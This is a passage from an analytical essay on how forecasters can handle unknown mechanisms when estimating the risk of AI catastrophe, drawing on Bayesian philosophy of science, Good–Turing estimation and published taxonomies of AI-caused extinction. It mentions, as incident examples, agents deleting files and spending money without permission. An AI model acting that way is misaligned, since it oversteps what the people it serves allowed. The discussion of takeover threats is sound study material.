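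In Salmon's historical example, the optician David Brewster pointed out in 1831 that sunlight passed through certain gases shows dark lines at very precise colours. Neither the wave theory of light nor the particle theory could explain these lines, which later played a part in the overthrow of classical physics. With hindsight, Salmon writes, the catch-all "was looking very strong" in 1831, but nobody at the time could have calculated how strong.

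Even the simplest calculation in the previous section assumed a likelihood for the catch-all. Deleting A and rescaling the rest gave 13.0%, which assumes that the proof against A was equally probable whether an unlisted mechanism will cause a catastrophe or nothing will. If the proof was twice as probable given an unlisted mechanism as given no catastrophe, with B and C unchanged, the estimate is 16/96, or 16.7%. If it was half as probable, the estimate is 10/90, or 11.1%.

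### Leaving the number open

Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn responded to the objection in 2016 by keeping the catch-all without giving its probability a numerical value. Their "open-minded Bayesianism" has a "vocal" and a "silent" version. De Heide (2021) writes out the approach in equations in *Bayesian learning*.

In the vocal version, the catch-all gets the symbol τ in place of a number, and its likelihood gets another symbol. Each listed hypothesis keeps the probability it would have if the list were complete, multiplied by 1 − τ. Since τ could be anything between 0 and 1, a whole set of probability assignments represents the forecaster's opinion, one for each value that τ and the unknown likelihood might take. In the running example, the three named mechanisms have 16 of the 96 points on listed rows, so the chance of catastrophe would be 16.7% if the list were complete. The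 overall estimate is then:

catastrophe estimate = τ + (1 − τ) × 16.7%

Setting τ to 4% gives the familiar 20%, and setting it to 20% gives 33.3%. Without a value for τ, the forecaster can say only that the estimate is above 16.7%, which would be an odd thing to report to a policymaker.

The silent version drops the symbols and makes every statement conditional on the list, so the forecaster reports 16.7% "if the list is complete" and gives no overall figure. Barnard had already objected to this approach because two probabilities of one third, worked out from different lists of alternatives, need not mean the same thing. Lindley replied that a third is a third and that he would bet at 2 to 1 on either. "Only if you knew that the condition was true," said Barnard, "but you do not." His objection applies to published estimates of AI risk. If one researcher considers three mechanisms and another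 considers ten, and both report 15%, they agree only if each has also allowed for mechanisms missing from their own list.

Wenmackers and Romeijn prefer a hybrid, in which the forecaster leaves the catch-all out until a new hypothesis arrives, then brings it in to give that hypothesis a share of its probability. How to set that share is a separate problem. De Heide's chapter raises two difficulties with the scheme as a whole. The first is that it is unclear what an "indefinite" probability is. If τ, the catch-all's probability, has a definite value that the forecaster doesn't know, that value limits how much probability new hypotheses can take from the catch-all. If τ has no definite value, it is unclear whether there is any limit.

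The other difficulty is that the scheme doesn't guarantee convergence on the truth. An ordinary Bayesian whose countable list of hypotheses includes the true one is practically certain to converge on it as evidence accumulates. De Heide shows that none of the open-minded versions preserves this guarantee, even after someone adds the true hypothesis to the list. An endless stream of new hypotheses, each tailored to fit the data so far, can keep taking probability away from the true one.

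### Giving the catch-all an ordinary credence

The alternative, which de Canson (2024) defends in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, is to treat the catch-all like any other proposition. She reconstructs the case against catch-alls in three steps: catch-alls are unintelligible, because nobody can say what they contain; unintelligible propositions are intractable, because nobody can work out how the evidence bears on them; and a theory that needs intractable propositions should be rejected.

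Her main reply, to the middle step, is that one can have evidence about a proposition without knowing its content. Suppose someone who has only ever heard of novels and poetry collections is given a wrapped book. The catch-all is that the book is something else. If the giver loves experimental literature, the recipient has good reason to think the catch-all likely, even without being able to say what the book might be. Likewise, a physicist who knows how many past theories scientists have abandoned has grounds for confidence that the right theory is still unwritten.

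De Canson also doubts that intelligibility distinguishes catch-alls from other propositions. Someone with no training in physics who hears that the candidates for a fundamental theory are supersymmetry, quantum gravity and "other" understands none of the three. Many propositions with clear content are also intractable, meaning that it is hard to assign them a probability, so a rule against intractable propositions would exclude much of what people use Bayesian methods for.

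This is convincing about the catch-all's probability, which several later critics had attacked, but it answers Salmon less completely. When de Canson quotes him on the catch-all's "utter intractability", she replaces his "likelihood on" with "probability of". A physicist who expects current theories to fail can give the catch-all a high probability and still be unable to say how probable dark lines in sunlight would be under an unwritten theory. But de Canson's examples do show that to fill in the row, a forecaster needs information about where surprises come from and how often they come. Four sources of such information are available, and they vary a good deal in quality.

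### Judgement and track records

The most direct method is to estimate the probability by judgment. In a 2002 survey of threats to human survival, *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom included a category called "something unforeseen", on the grounds that it would be foolish to assume that people had already imagined every serious danger. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord gave a similar category, unforeseen risks of human origin, about a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, compared with 1 in 10 for AI that is not aligned with human values and 1 in 6 for all risks together.

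Unforeseen risks thus make up about a fifth of Ord's total, the same share as the catch-all in the forecaster's table. This match is a coincidence and doesn't support the 4%, because Ord's category covers all human activity. An unlisted way for AI to cause a catastrophe could also belong under his figure for AI, which he does not break down by mechanism. A forecaster can follow Ord in giving unforeseen risks an explicit probability, but can't use his figure as the probability for unknown AI mechanisms.

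Nuclear engineers estimate the risk of a reactor accident by listing sequences of failures and adding up their probabilities, and they call the problem of missing sequences "completeness". The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, applied this method to two reactor designs. In 1978, a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that no such list can be complete in the mathematical sense. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 showed the kind of sequence a list can omit. A worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to the foam around some electrical cables, and the fire disabled safety systems that were supposed to back each other up.

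A forecaster could use a record of this kind to estimate what share of the risk comes from unknown mechanisms. Suppose one in five serious accidents in a comparable field happened by a route nobody had listed. If the same holds for AI, the named mechanisms account for four fifths of the risk. With those mechanisms at 16%, the total is 16/0.8, or 20%, which puts 4% in the catch-all. If half the accidents had happened by unlisted routes, the total would be 16/0.5, or 32%, with 16% in the catch-all and 68% on no catastrophe.

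Choosing a comparable field is difficult. Reactor designers know every part of the machine, and operators have run hundreds of reactors for decades. Nobody has a similar inventory of what an advanced AI system can do, so the unlisted share is probably larger for AI. Deciding which accidents were unlisted also takes judgement. An engineer can describe Browns Ferry as a fire, which everyone knew was possible, or as a fire that disabled several backups at once, which the designers had not allowed for.

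### Counting kinds of incident

*Good–Turing estimation* uses a sample to estimate the probability that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen. Statisticians call this probability the "missing mass." I. J. Good published the method in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, and ecologists use related methods to estimate how many species they have not yet caught. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the estimate of the missing mass as the fraction of observations whose kind has appeared exactly once.

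Suppose a forecaster has records of 40 AI incidents. Eighteen are leaks of private data, eleven are cases of an agent deleting files, and six are cases of an agent spending money without permission. The other five are each the only one of their kind. The chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is then about 5/40, or 12.5%. This estimate is the chance that a record picked at random from the 40 is of a kind that does not appear among the other 39.

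The estimate comes with a guarantee, but it is weak for small samples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a version that David McAllester and Luis Ortiz proved in 2003. With N observations, and with probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no more than

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N)

For 40 incidents and 95% confidence (γ = 0.05), the bound is 0.83. The guarantee is consistent with any true figure from 0 to 95%. The bound allows for the worst case, and typical errors are smaller, but reducing the bound to five percentage points would take more than 10,000 incidents.

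*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the method to machine-learning systems in use. It estimates how often a system will face situations with too few past examples, not just those with none. An engineer can use this estimate to decide when the system should decline to act. This use is sensible because the system will face a long series of situations much like those in the sample.

The 12.5% is the chance that an incident, if one happens, will be of a new kind, not the probability of a catastrophe. Most new kinds of incident will be minor. To estimate the probability of a catastrophe, the forecaster would also have to say how many incidents to expect and what fraction of the new kinds will be catastrophic. The estimate depends on that fraction, and the 40 incidents contain no information about it. With 1,000 future incidents and the chance of novelty staying at 12.5%, the risk is about 1.2% if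 one new-kind incident in 10,000 is catastrophic, and about 0.12% if one in 100,000 is.

The sample also doesn't suit Good–Turing, which assumes that every observation is an independent draw from one unchanging distribution. New AI systems change what can go wrong. And a catastrophe that killed everyone could never appear among the 40 records, for the reason Tegmark and Bostrom gave in the collider case.

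The result also depends on how finely the forecaster sorts the incidents. If the five unusual ones all count as "agent exceeds its instructions", no kind appears exactly once, so the estimate drops to zero. If the forecaster records every incident in enough detail, each of the 40 becomes its own kind and the estimate rises to 100%. Forecasters have no agreed way to divide AI incidents into kinds, as biologists largely do for species.

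### Lists that cover every case

Critch and Tsimerman call their five categories of AI-caused killing exhaustive. This is true by definition, because any killing that does not fit one of the four intentional categories counts as unintended. A separate row for "something else" would be empty, so a catch-all might seem unnecessary.

But this only moves the unknown mechanisms into the categories. The category for unintended killing covers every way AI could kill nearly everyone without anyone meaning it to. Critch and Tsimerman illustrate it with a single story, in which robots gain legal rights and come to dominate the economy, solar panels and other machinery replace farmland, and most of the remaining humans starve. Showing that this story could not happen would rule out one mechanism but not the rest of the category. Each of the five categories needs its own catch-all for unknown mechanisms,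 and the taxonomy does not supply probabilities for any of them.

The five categories of killing are also exhaustive only for the outcome they describe. Critch and Tsimerman leave out extinction through falling birth rates. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilisation and from a permanent loss of human influence over the future, which people could survive in material comfort. A forecaster who counts that loss of influence as a catastrophe can't place it in any of the five categories.

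An exhaustive taxonomy is still useful because it shows where the list of mechanisms has gaps. A forecaster whose A, B and C all involve an AI system that intends harm will notice that four categories are empty. Filling them turns part of the catch-all into named mechanisms that people can study and perhaps refute. For the rest, the best method available is a judgement informed by track records, which is too rough to justify a single figure. If the forecaster thinks that between 10% and 50% of the risk comes from unlisted mechanisms, and keeps the named ones at 16%, the estimate of total risk is a range from 17.8% to 32%.

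### Unknown protective factors

Besides unknown dangers, there may be safeguards that nobody has thought of, such as a technique that makes AI systems easier to control, a physical limit on what they can do, or a political reaction that stops a dangerous project in time.

Unknown factors could prevent a permanent disaster at many points. Sienicki and Sienicki describe one typical path to such a disaster as a chain of seven stages, in which a hazardous process has serious effects, these spread, intervention fails, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and attempts at recovery fail too. They say that each of the six steps between stages needs its own argument. Suppose that at each step there is a 5% chance that some factor missing from everyone's analysis breaks the chain. The chance that no such factor breaks it at any step is 0.95 to the sixth power, or 73.5%, so unknown factors would prevent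 more than a quarter of the permanent disasters that would otherwise happen.

Unknown protective factors can change the forecaster's estimate as much as unknown dangers can. Suppose such factors would stop one in five of the catastrophes the forecaster expects.

| What the forecaster allows for | Catastrophe estimate |
|---|---|
| Listed mechanisms and known safeguards only | 16.7% |
| Unknown dangers as well | 20% |
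| Unknown safeguards as well, but not unknown dangers | 13.3% |
| Both | 16% |

Allowing for both unknown dangers and unknown safeguards gives almost the same estimate as ignoring both. A forecaster who allows only for unknown dangers gets 20%, and one who allows only for unknown safeguards gets 13.3%. Neither has a better reason than the other for considering only one kind of surprise. The vocal version of open-minded Bayesianism is also one-sided when applied to this table. Every possible value of τ raises the estimate above 16.7%, because the only unlisted possibilities the table allows for are catastrophes.

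The forecaster should make the deduction only if the 8% for mechanism A doesn't already allow for unknown safeguards. That figure is meant to be the chance that a catastrophe will actually happen by that route. A forecaster who reached it by judging the whole outcome, perhaps from how often feared technologies have turned out to be manageable, has already allowed for unexpected help, and reducing the figure would count that help twice. The deduction is appropriate if the forecaster instead multiplied the chance that the mechanism operates by the chance that each known safeguard fails, because that calculation leaves out unknown safeguards. Dung remarks that a sum over listed routes is only a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe. This holds if the figures for those routes already allow for unknown safeguards, but otherwise the true total could be above or below the sum.

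## What failed arguments say about threats nobody has conceived

A forecaster may have to revise the catch-all estimate when critics refute the listed mechanisms. Rescaling alone raises it from 4% to 4.8% once A, B and C are gone, but this assumes that the refutations carry no information about unlisted mechanisms. The three failed arguments could be a reason to lower the catch-all, if they suggest that fears about AI tend to be mistaken, or to raise it, if they suggest that people are bad at working out where the danger lies. Philosophers of science have long had a similar argument over what the failure of past theories implies about theories nobody has thought of yet.

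### The problem of unconceived alternatives

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher P. Kyle Stanford argued that today's best scientific theories probably have serious rivals that no scientist has imagined. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, sets out the reasoning, which has five steps:

1. Scientists often arrive at a fundamental theory by eliminative inference. They consider the available candidates, refute or discredit all but one, and accept the survivor.
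2. This method is reliable only if the candidates included all the serious possibilities.
3. In the past they often did not. Scientists accepted theories without thinking of rivals that fitted the evidence of the day equally well, and that later scientists came to prefer.
4. Scientists today are probably in the same position.
5. So today's fundamental theories probably have serious unconceived rivals, and people should use those theories without believing that they are literally true.

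Most of the book defends the third step with a detailed history of nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Charles Darwin thought that parents' features directly cause those of their offspring, and did not consider that both might come from a common cause, the genetic material. It did not occur to August Weismann that a specialised cell could still contain a complete copy of the organism's hereditary information. Stanford leaves aside far-fetched possibilities, such as a demon who deceives everyone. The alternatives that Darwin and Weismann missed were serious, because later scientists accepted them.

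Earlier philosophers had made parts of this argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* traces it to John Stuart Mill, who wrote that there are probably a thousand possible hypotheses that our minds are "unfitted to conceive". In the 1970s and 1980s, Lawrence Sklar described "transient underdetermination", in which the evidence so far supports two theories equally well but future evidence could separate them. Sklar assumed that there are many unconceived theories of this kind. Kyle Stanford looked for evidence for that assumption in the historical record.

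The other forerunner is Bas van Fraassen, who in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) criticized inference to the best explanation, the practice of believing whichever available hypothesis explains the evidence best. People can compare only the hypotheses that somebody has proposed, so the winner may be "the best of a bad lot". Believing the winner therefore requires already believing that the truth is probably among the candidates, and the comparison does not support that belief.

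A forecaster who refutes the arguments for threats A, B and C and concludes that AI is safe is reasoning by elimination, and so is one who dismisses A and B and concludes that C is how the catastrophe will happen. Both rely on a list that may be what van Fraassen calls a "bad lot", because it may omit the real threat. He considers the objection that people have to choose from the hypotheses they have, and replies that circumstances can force someone to act on the best available option but not to believe that it is a good one. Similarly, a government has to decide which AI threats to prepare for and can prepare specifically only for those someone has described, but its choice should not be taken as an estimate of the danger from other threats.

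### A limit on eliminative inference

Ruhmkorff's later paper in the journal *Synthese*, *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, restates the argument in terms of probabilities. If no evidence counts against the catch-all, then even after every listed rival has been refuted, the credence in a hypothesis H can be no higher than:

P(H) ÷ (P(H) + P(catch-all))

Suppose scientists think that some unconceived theory is likely to be at least as plausible as their best one. They should then consider the catch-all at least as probable as the best theory, which limits the best theory's probability to about one half, too low for belief. In the forecaster's table, the limit for "no catastrophe" is 95.2%, the probability it reached once A, B and C were gone. To lower that limit to one half, the forecaster would have to think a catastrophe by an unlisted route as probable as no catastrophe.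 The history of science supports that no more than Shimony's reasoning supported a large catastrophe estimate.

The paper also discusses where the problem of unconceived alternatives applies. Stanford limits it to fields where there is good reason to doubt that scientists can exhaust the possibilities. But if people are bad at judging whether they have considered everything, they will also be bad at identifying those fields. A list that seems complete is weak evidence that nothing is missing, because the scientists in Stanford's cases thought their lists were complete too. A field's history is also hard to use as evidence. For example, modern genetics differs so much from Darwin's theory of heredity that it is unclear what one implies about the other.

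Even a list that is complete by definition may be too coarse to be useful. For decades, researchers debated whether modern humans evolved in Africa and then spread, or evolved in several regions at once. These options and their combinations covered every case, but as genetic data accumulated, researchers ended up comparing many theories about how much different populations had interbred. Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy of AI catastrophes has the same limitation.

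Ruhmkorff finds more promise in a method that John Ioannidis used to explain why so many published medical findings are wrong. Ioannidis looked at features of the research itself, such as small samples and a preference for publishing positive results. A forecaster could likewise ask whether the people looking for AI threats have similar training, rely on the same funders or repeat one another's assumptions. The answers would be better evidence about the catch-all than a general lesson from the history of physics or biology.

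The "cathedral problem" of the title is that evidence that the list is complete may arrive only after generations of stable science, much as medieval masons did not live to see their cathedrals finished. Ruhmkorff tentatively concludes that scientists may meanwhile be optimistic or pessimistic about the catch-all, partly because some would work harder on a theory they believed. This reason does not apply to a forecaster whose job is to report a risk, because a figure chosen for its effect on morale would mislead anyone who used it.

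### Other objections

Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith objected in 2008 that Stanford's evidence is mainly about individuals. Darwin, Galton and Weismann each missed an important possibility, but other scientists found it within a few decades. A large community with plenty of time may therefore find alternatives that each member alone would probably miss.

Stanford answers that there may be too many alternatives for any community to exhaust. Ruhmkorff replies in the 2011 paper that the historical cases do not show this, just as people's frequent failure to notice tigers does not show that there are probably tigers around. The sample is also biased, because Stanford looked at successive theories of the same phenomenon, and at most one of those can be right. Such a sequence would contain a string of failures even if there had been only a handful of serious possibilities. In that case,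 each failure would leave fewer possibilities and make the current theory more likely to be true.

*A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* adds that nobody has precisely defined what makes an unconceived alternative relevant. Forecasters who try to count past oversights about AI threats face the same difficulty as those who sort AI incidents into kinds.

Other philosophers have defended the forms of inference that van Fraassen and Stanford criticise. Schupbach (2013), in *Is the Bad Lot Objection Just Misguided?*, argues that if a bad list of candidates were a serious problem for inference to the best explanation, it would be one for every kind of inference. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, proposes using inference to the best explanation only after forming justified beliefs about the whole set of easily available explanations, which usually means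 late in an inquiry. This condition suits forecasters because refuting three mechanisms early in a field's development is weak evidence of safety, while refuting the same three after a long and varied search would be much stronger evidence.

### Two lessons from the same failures

Ruhmkorff concludes that the past failures of scientific theories can support either pessimism or optimism about present ones, depending on how many ways there are to fail. Failed threat arguments are similarly ambiguous, and a small model shows what determines whether they support pessimism or optimism.

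Suppose the forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI is a dangerous domain, meaning a technology that offers many routes to catastrophe. In a dangerous domain, a threat argument has a 60% chance of surviving scrutiny, and the risk from unlisted mechanisms is 15%. In a safer domain, the argument has a 20% chance of surviving, and the unlisted risk is 1%. The forecaster's overall figure for unlisted risk is then:

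0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 1% = 6.6%

An argument fails 40% of the time in a dangerous domain and 80% of the time in a safer one, so each failure has a likelihood ratio of 1/2 and halves the odds that the domain is dangerous.

| Independent failures | Credence that the domain is dangerous | Unlisted risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 6.6% |
| 1 | 25% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 14.3% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 7.7% | 2.1% |

The optimistic lesson is that the failures lower the estimated risk from mechanisms nobody has described, because they suggest that alarming arguments about AI tend to be wrong.

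This effect depends entirely on the difference between the 40% and 80% failure rates. Arguments about a speculative subject might fail 80% of the time whether or not the subject is dangerous, because it is hard to reason about. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and the unlisted risk would stay at 6.6% however many arguments failed. A forecaster who wants to lower the catch-all therefore needs a reason to think that arguments about real dangers fail less often, such as a record of how early warnings about other technologies turned out.

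Arguments that survive also have to count. Each survivor has a likelihood ratio of 60:20, so it triples the odds that the domain is dangerous. If critics examined five arguments and two survived, the odds go from 40:60 to 45:60, and the credence rises slightly, from 40% to 42.9%. Someone who counts only the three retired arguments would report 7.7%. This is the same kind of bias that Ruhmkorff found in Stanford's history of heredity.

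The model needs to allow for researchers who look in the wrong places if it is to produce the pessimistic lesson. Suppose the forecaster splits the 40% evenly between dangerous domains where researchers are good at spotting the real mechanisms and those where they are poor at it. Researchers who are good at it leave little danger off the list, while those who are poor at it miss most of the danger and make arguments that fail as often as arguments in a safer domain.

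| Hypothesis | Credence before | Chance that an argument fails | Credence after three failures | Unlisted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer domain | 60% | 80% | 72.7% | 1% |
| Dangerous, researchers good at spotting mechanisms | 20% | 40% | 3.0% | 1% |
| Dangerous, researchers poor at spotting mechanisms | 20% | 80% | 24.2% | 15% |

The credence that the domain is dangerous falls from 40% to 27.3%, as the optimist expects. But the unlisted risk rises from 3.8% to 4.4%, as the pessimist expects, because the failures have nearly eliminated the hypothesis in which researchers know where to look. Both can be right because the optimist's lesson is about how dangerous the technology is, while the pessimist's is about where any remaining danger lies.

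Whether the failures are mainly evidence about the researchers or about the technology depends on how confident the forecaster was at the start. For someone who begins 90% sure that the domain is dangerous, with that 90% split evenly as before, they are mainly evidence about the researchers, and unlisted risk rises from 7.3% to 11.4%. For someone who begins at 40%, they are mainly evidence about the technology, and unlisted risk rises by only 0.6 percentage points. A forecaster who had assigned 16% to the three refuted mechanisms would still end up with a much lower catastrophe estimate.

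### When a fruitless search is evidence of safety

Particle physicists have had to ask whether failing to find an alternative to a theory can support it, because experiments are far from being able to test some of their theories. Hartmann (2016), in *Assessing Scientific Theories*, gives the example of string theory, whose supporters sometimes point out that it meets several demands on a fundamental theory and that, despite much effort, nobody has found another theory that does. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, work out when this reasoning is valid.

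Their model includes a quantity that nobody can observe, the number of acceptable alternatives to the theory. The fewer alternatives exist, the more likely scientists are to find none, and the more likely the existing theory is to be right. A failed search is thus evidence that few alternatives exist, which in turn is evidence for the theory.

For example, suppose a theory is equally likely to have few or many alternatives. It has a 60% chance of being right if there are few and a 20% chance if there are many, for an average of 40%. Suppose also that a search for alternatives finds none 90% of the time when there are few and 60% of the time when there are many. A search that finds none then raises the chance that there are few from 50% to 60%, which raises the theory's probability from 40% to 44%.

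The increase is small because a search can also fail when the problem is too hard for the people working on it. If the problem is so hard that searches nearly always fail, a failed search shows almost nothing. Dawid and colleagues include this difficulty in their model and assume it is independent of the number of alternatives. *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a more general version of the result without that assumption.

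Critics have mostly questioned how much the result achieves. Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objects that it begs the question, because it can't persuade anyone who doubts that theories can gain support without observations. *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* (2018) argues that the formal result cannot play the central role Dawid wanted for it in defending string theory. Dawid, in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the starting probabilities needed for a significant effect are plausible in a successful field of research.

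To apply the argument to AI, let the theory be that AI is safe, and let the alternatives be working mechanisms, meaning routes to catastrophe that would survive scrutiny. People have searched for such a mechanism, and suppose that every candidate so far has failed. Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, gives a formula for this kind of situation. Write p for the prior probability that there is nothing to find, and s for the sensitivity of the search, which is the chance that it would have succeeded if there were something to find. Then:

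P(nothing exists, given that nothing was found) = 1 ÷ (1 + (1 − s) × (1/p − 1))

A highly sensitive search can make up for a low prior. In Dellsén's example, the prior is only 20%, but a fruitless search with 90% sensitivity raises it to 71.4%. If a forecaster starts with a 60% probability that no working mechanism exists, a fruitless search raises it to 93.8% at 90% sensitivity, 75% at 50% sensitivity, and 62.5% at 10% sensitivity.

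Nobody can measure sensitivity directly, so Dellsén proposes four rough indicators: how easily people can form ideas about the subject, how open researchers are to new ones, how large and skilled their community is, and how long they have been looking. Dellsén uses them to answer Stanford. Augustin-Jean Fresnel's theory that light travels through a material ether went less than four decades without a rival before James Clerk Maxwell proposed one in 1855, and few physicists were working during that time. Einstein's photon theory dates from 1905, and the profession has been far larger since then. The absence of a rival is therefore better evidence for the photon theory than it was for Fresnel's. Dellsén concedes that the indicators can mislead, since Newton's mechanics had a large following for a very long time before Einstein replaced it.

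By these standards, a search for AI threats that found nothing would so far be modest evidence of safety. Some threats may be hard to conceive of because they depend on abilities that no present system has. The field is also young compared with genetics or optics, and new AI systems can make part of the earlier search out of date. The evidence would be much stronger if many people with different backgrounds and good incentives to report threats kept studying systems whose abilities had stopped changing, and still found nothing. If researchers stopped looking because funders lost interest, later years without a discovery would add almost no evidence.

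### Shifting arguments in AI safety

Richard Ngo and Wei Dai have both discussed what failed arguments imply for their own field, AI safety. Ngo's *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) identified at least six distinct arguments for the same conclusion. Ngo considered this variety weak evidence against the arguments' quality, since people who keep a conclusion while their reasons for it change may be reasoning towards an answer they want. But Ngo also credited Beth Barnes with a counterexample. People who worried about nuclear weapons before anyone had built one might have given at least four different arguments, and their concern would still have been reasonable.

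Dai replied that many of the supposedly new arguments dated from the field's early days and had just received less attention. Ngo offered three possible explanations for the shifts: newcomers had rejected the original arguments and developed their own, some of the original proponents had changed their minds, or only the emphasis had changed. Ngo thought that, for a field of a given size, the first two would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. Dai objected that some such turnover would be expected even in an important field, so only turnover beyond that level would count as evidence. Ngo answered that the expected amount "is not a special point". Ngo had found more shifts than expected and so had become slightly less confident. Dai agreed that this made sense and said that the two had been talking about different updates.

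Likelihood ratios show what those updates were. Suppose that an important field abandons three of its arguments on average over some period, and an unimportant one abandons five, with the numbers following a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. If k is the number of abandoned arguments, the likelihood ratio in favour of importance is:

e² × (3/5)^k

Each additional abandoned argument multiplies the odds by 3/5, no matter how many came before it. Ngo was therefore right that people should become less confident when they discover more abandoned arguments than they had thought there were, whatever the expected number. Someone who knew of three and then learns of three more should multiply the odds by about 0.22.

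Dai was right that the record as a whole may not count against the field. With three abandoned arguments, the likelihood ratio is about 1.6, which favours importance. With six, it is about 0.34, which favours unimportance. But the record becomes unfavourable at about four abandoned arguments, not as soon as the number exceeds the three expected in an important field. At four, the ratio is 0.96, so the evidence is almost neutral.

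The averages of three and five are invented, and the direction of the evidence depends on them. An important field might attract more critics and so abandon more arguments, which is why Ngo's proviso about the size of the field matters. Changes of emphasis should not be counted. It is also difficult to decide what counts as one argument. Ngo later noted in the post that several of its arguments were really facets of a single one. If four arguments depend entirely on one premise, refuting that premise counts as one failure. In the simple dangerous-domain model, one failure would lower the unlisted risk from 6.6% to 4.5%, whereas four independent failures would lower it to 1.6%.

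## Adding a newly conceived mechanism without counting it twice

While critics strike some mechanisms off the forecaster's list, other people think of new ones. Suppose the forecaster still has the original table, with 20% on catastrophe and 4% of that in the catch-all, and a colleague describes mechanism D, which nobody had considered. There is no new evidence from experiments or from the behavior of AI systems. The forecaster has to decide how much credence to give D and which rows to take it from.

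### Why this is not ordinary learning

Philosophers and economists call this awareness growth, which means coming to consider a new possibility. Conditionalising cannot handle it, because it only removes possibilities. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, describes how someone who can only conditionalise must start the new possibility at zero, because their credences in the old ones already sum to 1. It then stays at zero, since multiplying odds of zero by any likelihood ratio gives zero. A physicist who followed this procedure in 1915 would have given Einstein's new theory of gravity zero credence, whatever they went on to observe.

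*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) contrasts ordinary evidence, which shrinks the set of possibilities, with discovery, which can enlarge it. In one of its examples, French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes that carry yellow fever bred in the water, a connection the doctors had not conceived of.

The bowls also suggest that new threats often follow retired ones partly because a safeguard against one danger can create another. Refuting a mechanism also requires studying AI systems closely, which suggests further possibilities. And people who still expect a catastrophe after losing an argument have a motive to look for a replacement. Aronowitz argues in *The Problem of New Theories* that how one should treat a new theory depends partly on where it came from, since some people build theories in stages from what they know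 and others arrive at them on a whim.

### Two ways to make room

The forecaster can take D's credence out of the catch-all, or give D new weight and rescale everything. The table shows the results if D takes 1 of the catch-all's 4 points, and if it gets 5 new points, which brings the total to 105.

| Hypothesis | Before | D taken from the catch-all | D given fresh weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism A | 8% | 8% | 7.6% |
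| Mechanism B | 5% | 5% | 4.8% |
| Mechanism C | 3% | 3% | 2.9% |
| Mechanism D | – | 1% | 4.8% |
| Catch-all | 4% | 3% | 3.8% |
| No catastrophe | 80% | 80% | 76.2% |
| **Catastrophe estimate** | **20%** | **20%** | **23.8%** |

The last column follows a rule called reverse Bayesianism, at least on the face of it. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, state the rule in a general form. Take any two basic propositions H and K that cannot both be true and that each had some credence. If P is the credence before awareness grows and P⁺ the credence afterwards, then:

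P(H) ÷ P(K) = P⁺(H) ÷ P⁺(K)

A basic proposition is a simple claim without "not", "and" or "or". If the rule also covered pairs such as "A" and "not A", which always sum to 1, no old credence could change and there would be no room for an outside possibility. The process is conditionalising run backwards, which is where the name comes from. Deleting D from the last column and rescaling gives the original table back. The rule does not determine how much weight D should have, so the 5 points are the forecaster's own judgement.

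The philosopher Richard Bradley defends a version that *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2020) illustrates with the weather. Someone gives a 20% chance to a cold and cloudy day, then realises that the day might also be humid or not. Bradley advises keeping the 20% and dividing it between the humid and non-humid cases. This is called *refinement*, because the new distinction only subdivides old possibilities. In *expansion*, the person instead realises that the day might be misty, and mist excludes everything considered so far. The old credences must then shrink to make room, but cold rain at 40% and cold snow at 10% should keep their ratio of 4 to 1.

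Adding D is a refinement because the forecaster's table already had a place for it in the catch-all. De Canson argues that all awareness growth is refinement in this sense. The recipient of the wrapped book, who had considered only novels, poetry and "something else", learns that short stories exist. "Something else" then splits into short stories and a smaller "something else still", and every old proposition remains.

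The old propositions survive, so the forecaster can check how their probabilities have changed. The old catch-all is now the claim that a catastrophe will come through D or something still unlisted. In the last column of the table, that claim has 9 points out of 105, or 8.6%, up from 4%. Its odds have risen from 4:96 to 9:96, equivalent to an update with a likelihood ratio of 2.25. So a forecaster who gives D fresh weight has treated the colleague's idea as evidence, 2.25 times as probable if a mechanism missing from the original list will cause a catastrophe as if none will. Without a reason for that figure, the forecaster has counted D twice, once in the original 4 points and again in the new 5. The ratio of the old catch-all to the other rows has also changed, so the column appeared to follow reverse Bayesianism only because the label "catch-all" had changed its meaning.

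Steele and Stefánsson reject the idea that everyone must have a catch-all covering all possibilities, and they treat some discoveries as true expansions. But their later book, *Beyond Uncertainty*, allows a more modest catch-all for people who expect to become aware of more possibilities, and accepts that such people refine it when they make a discovery. The two accounts therefore imply the same bookkeeping for a forecaster who already has a row for unknown mechanisms.

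A mechanism that seems new may also be a version of an old one. If D turns out to be a particular way for A to happen, its credence should come out of A's 8%. Entering D on a separate row while leaving A at 8% would count the same futures twice.

### The other tenant and the other tails

Mahtani shows that reverse Bayesianism is not a safe rule even for forecasters without a catch-all. She gives two cases that have the same formal structure but call for different answers.

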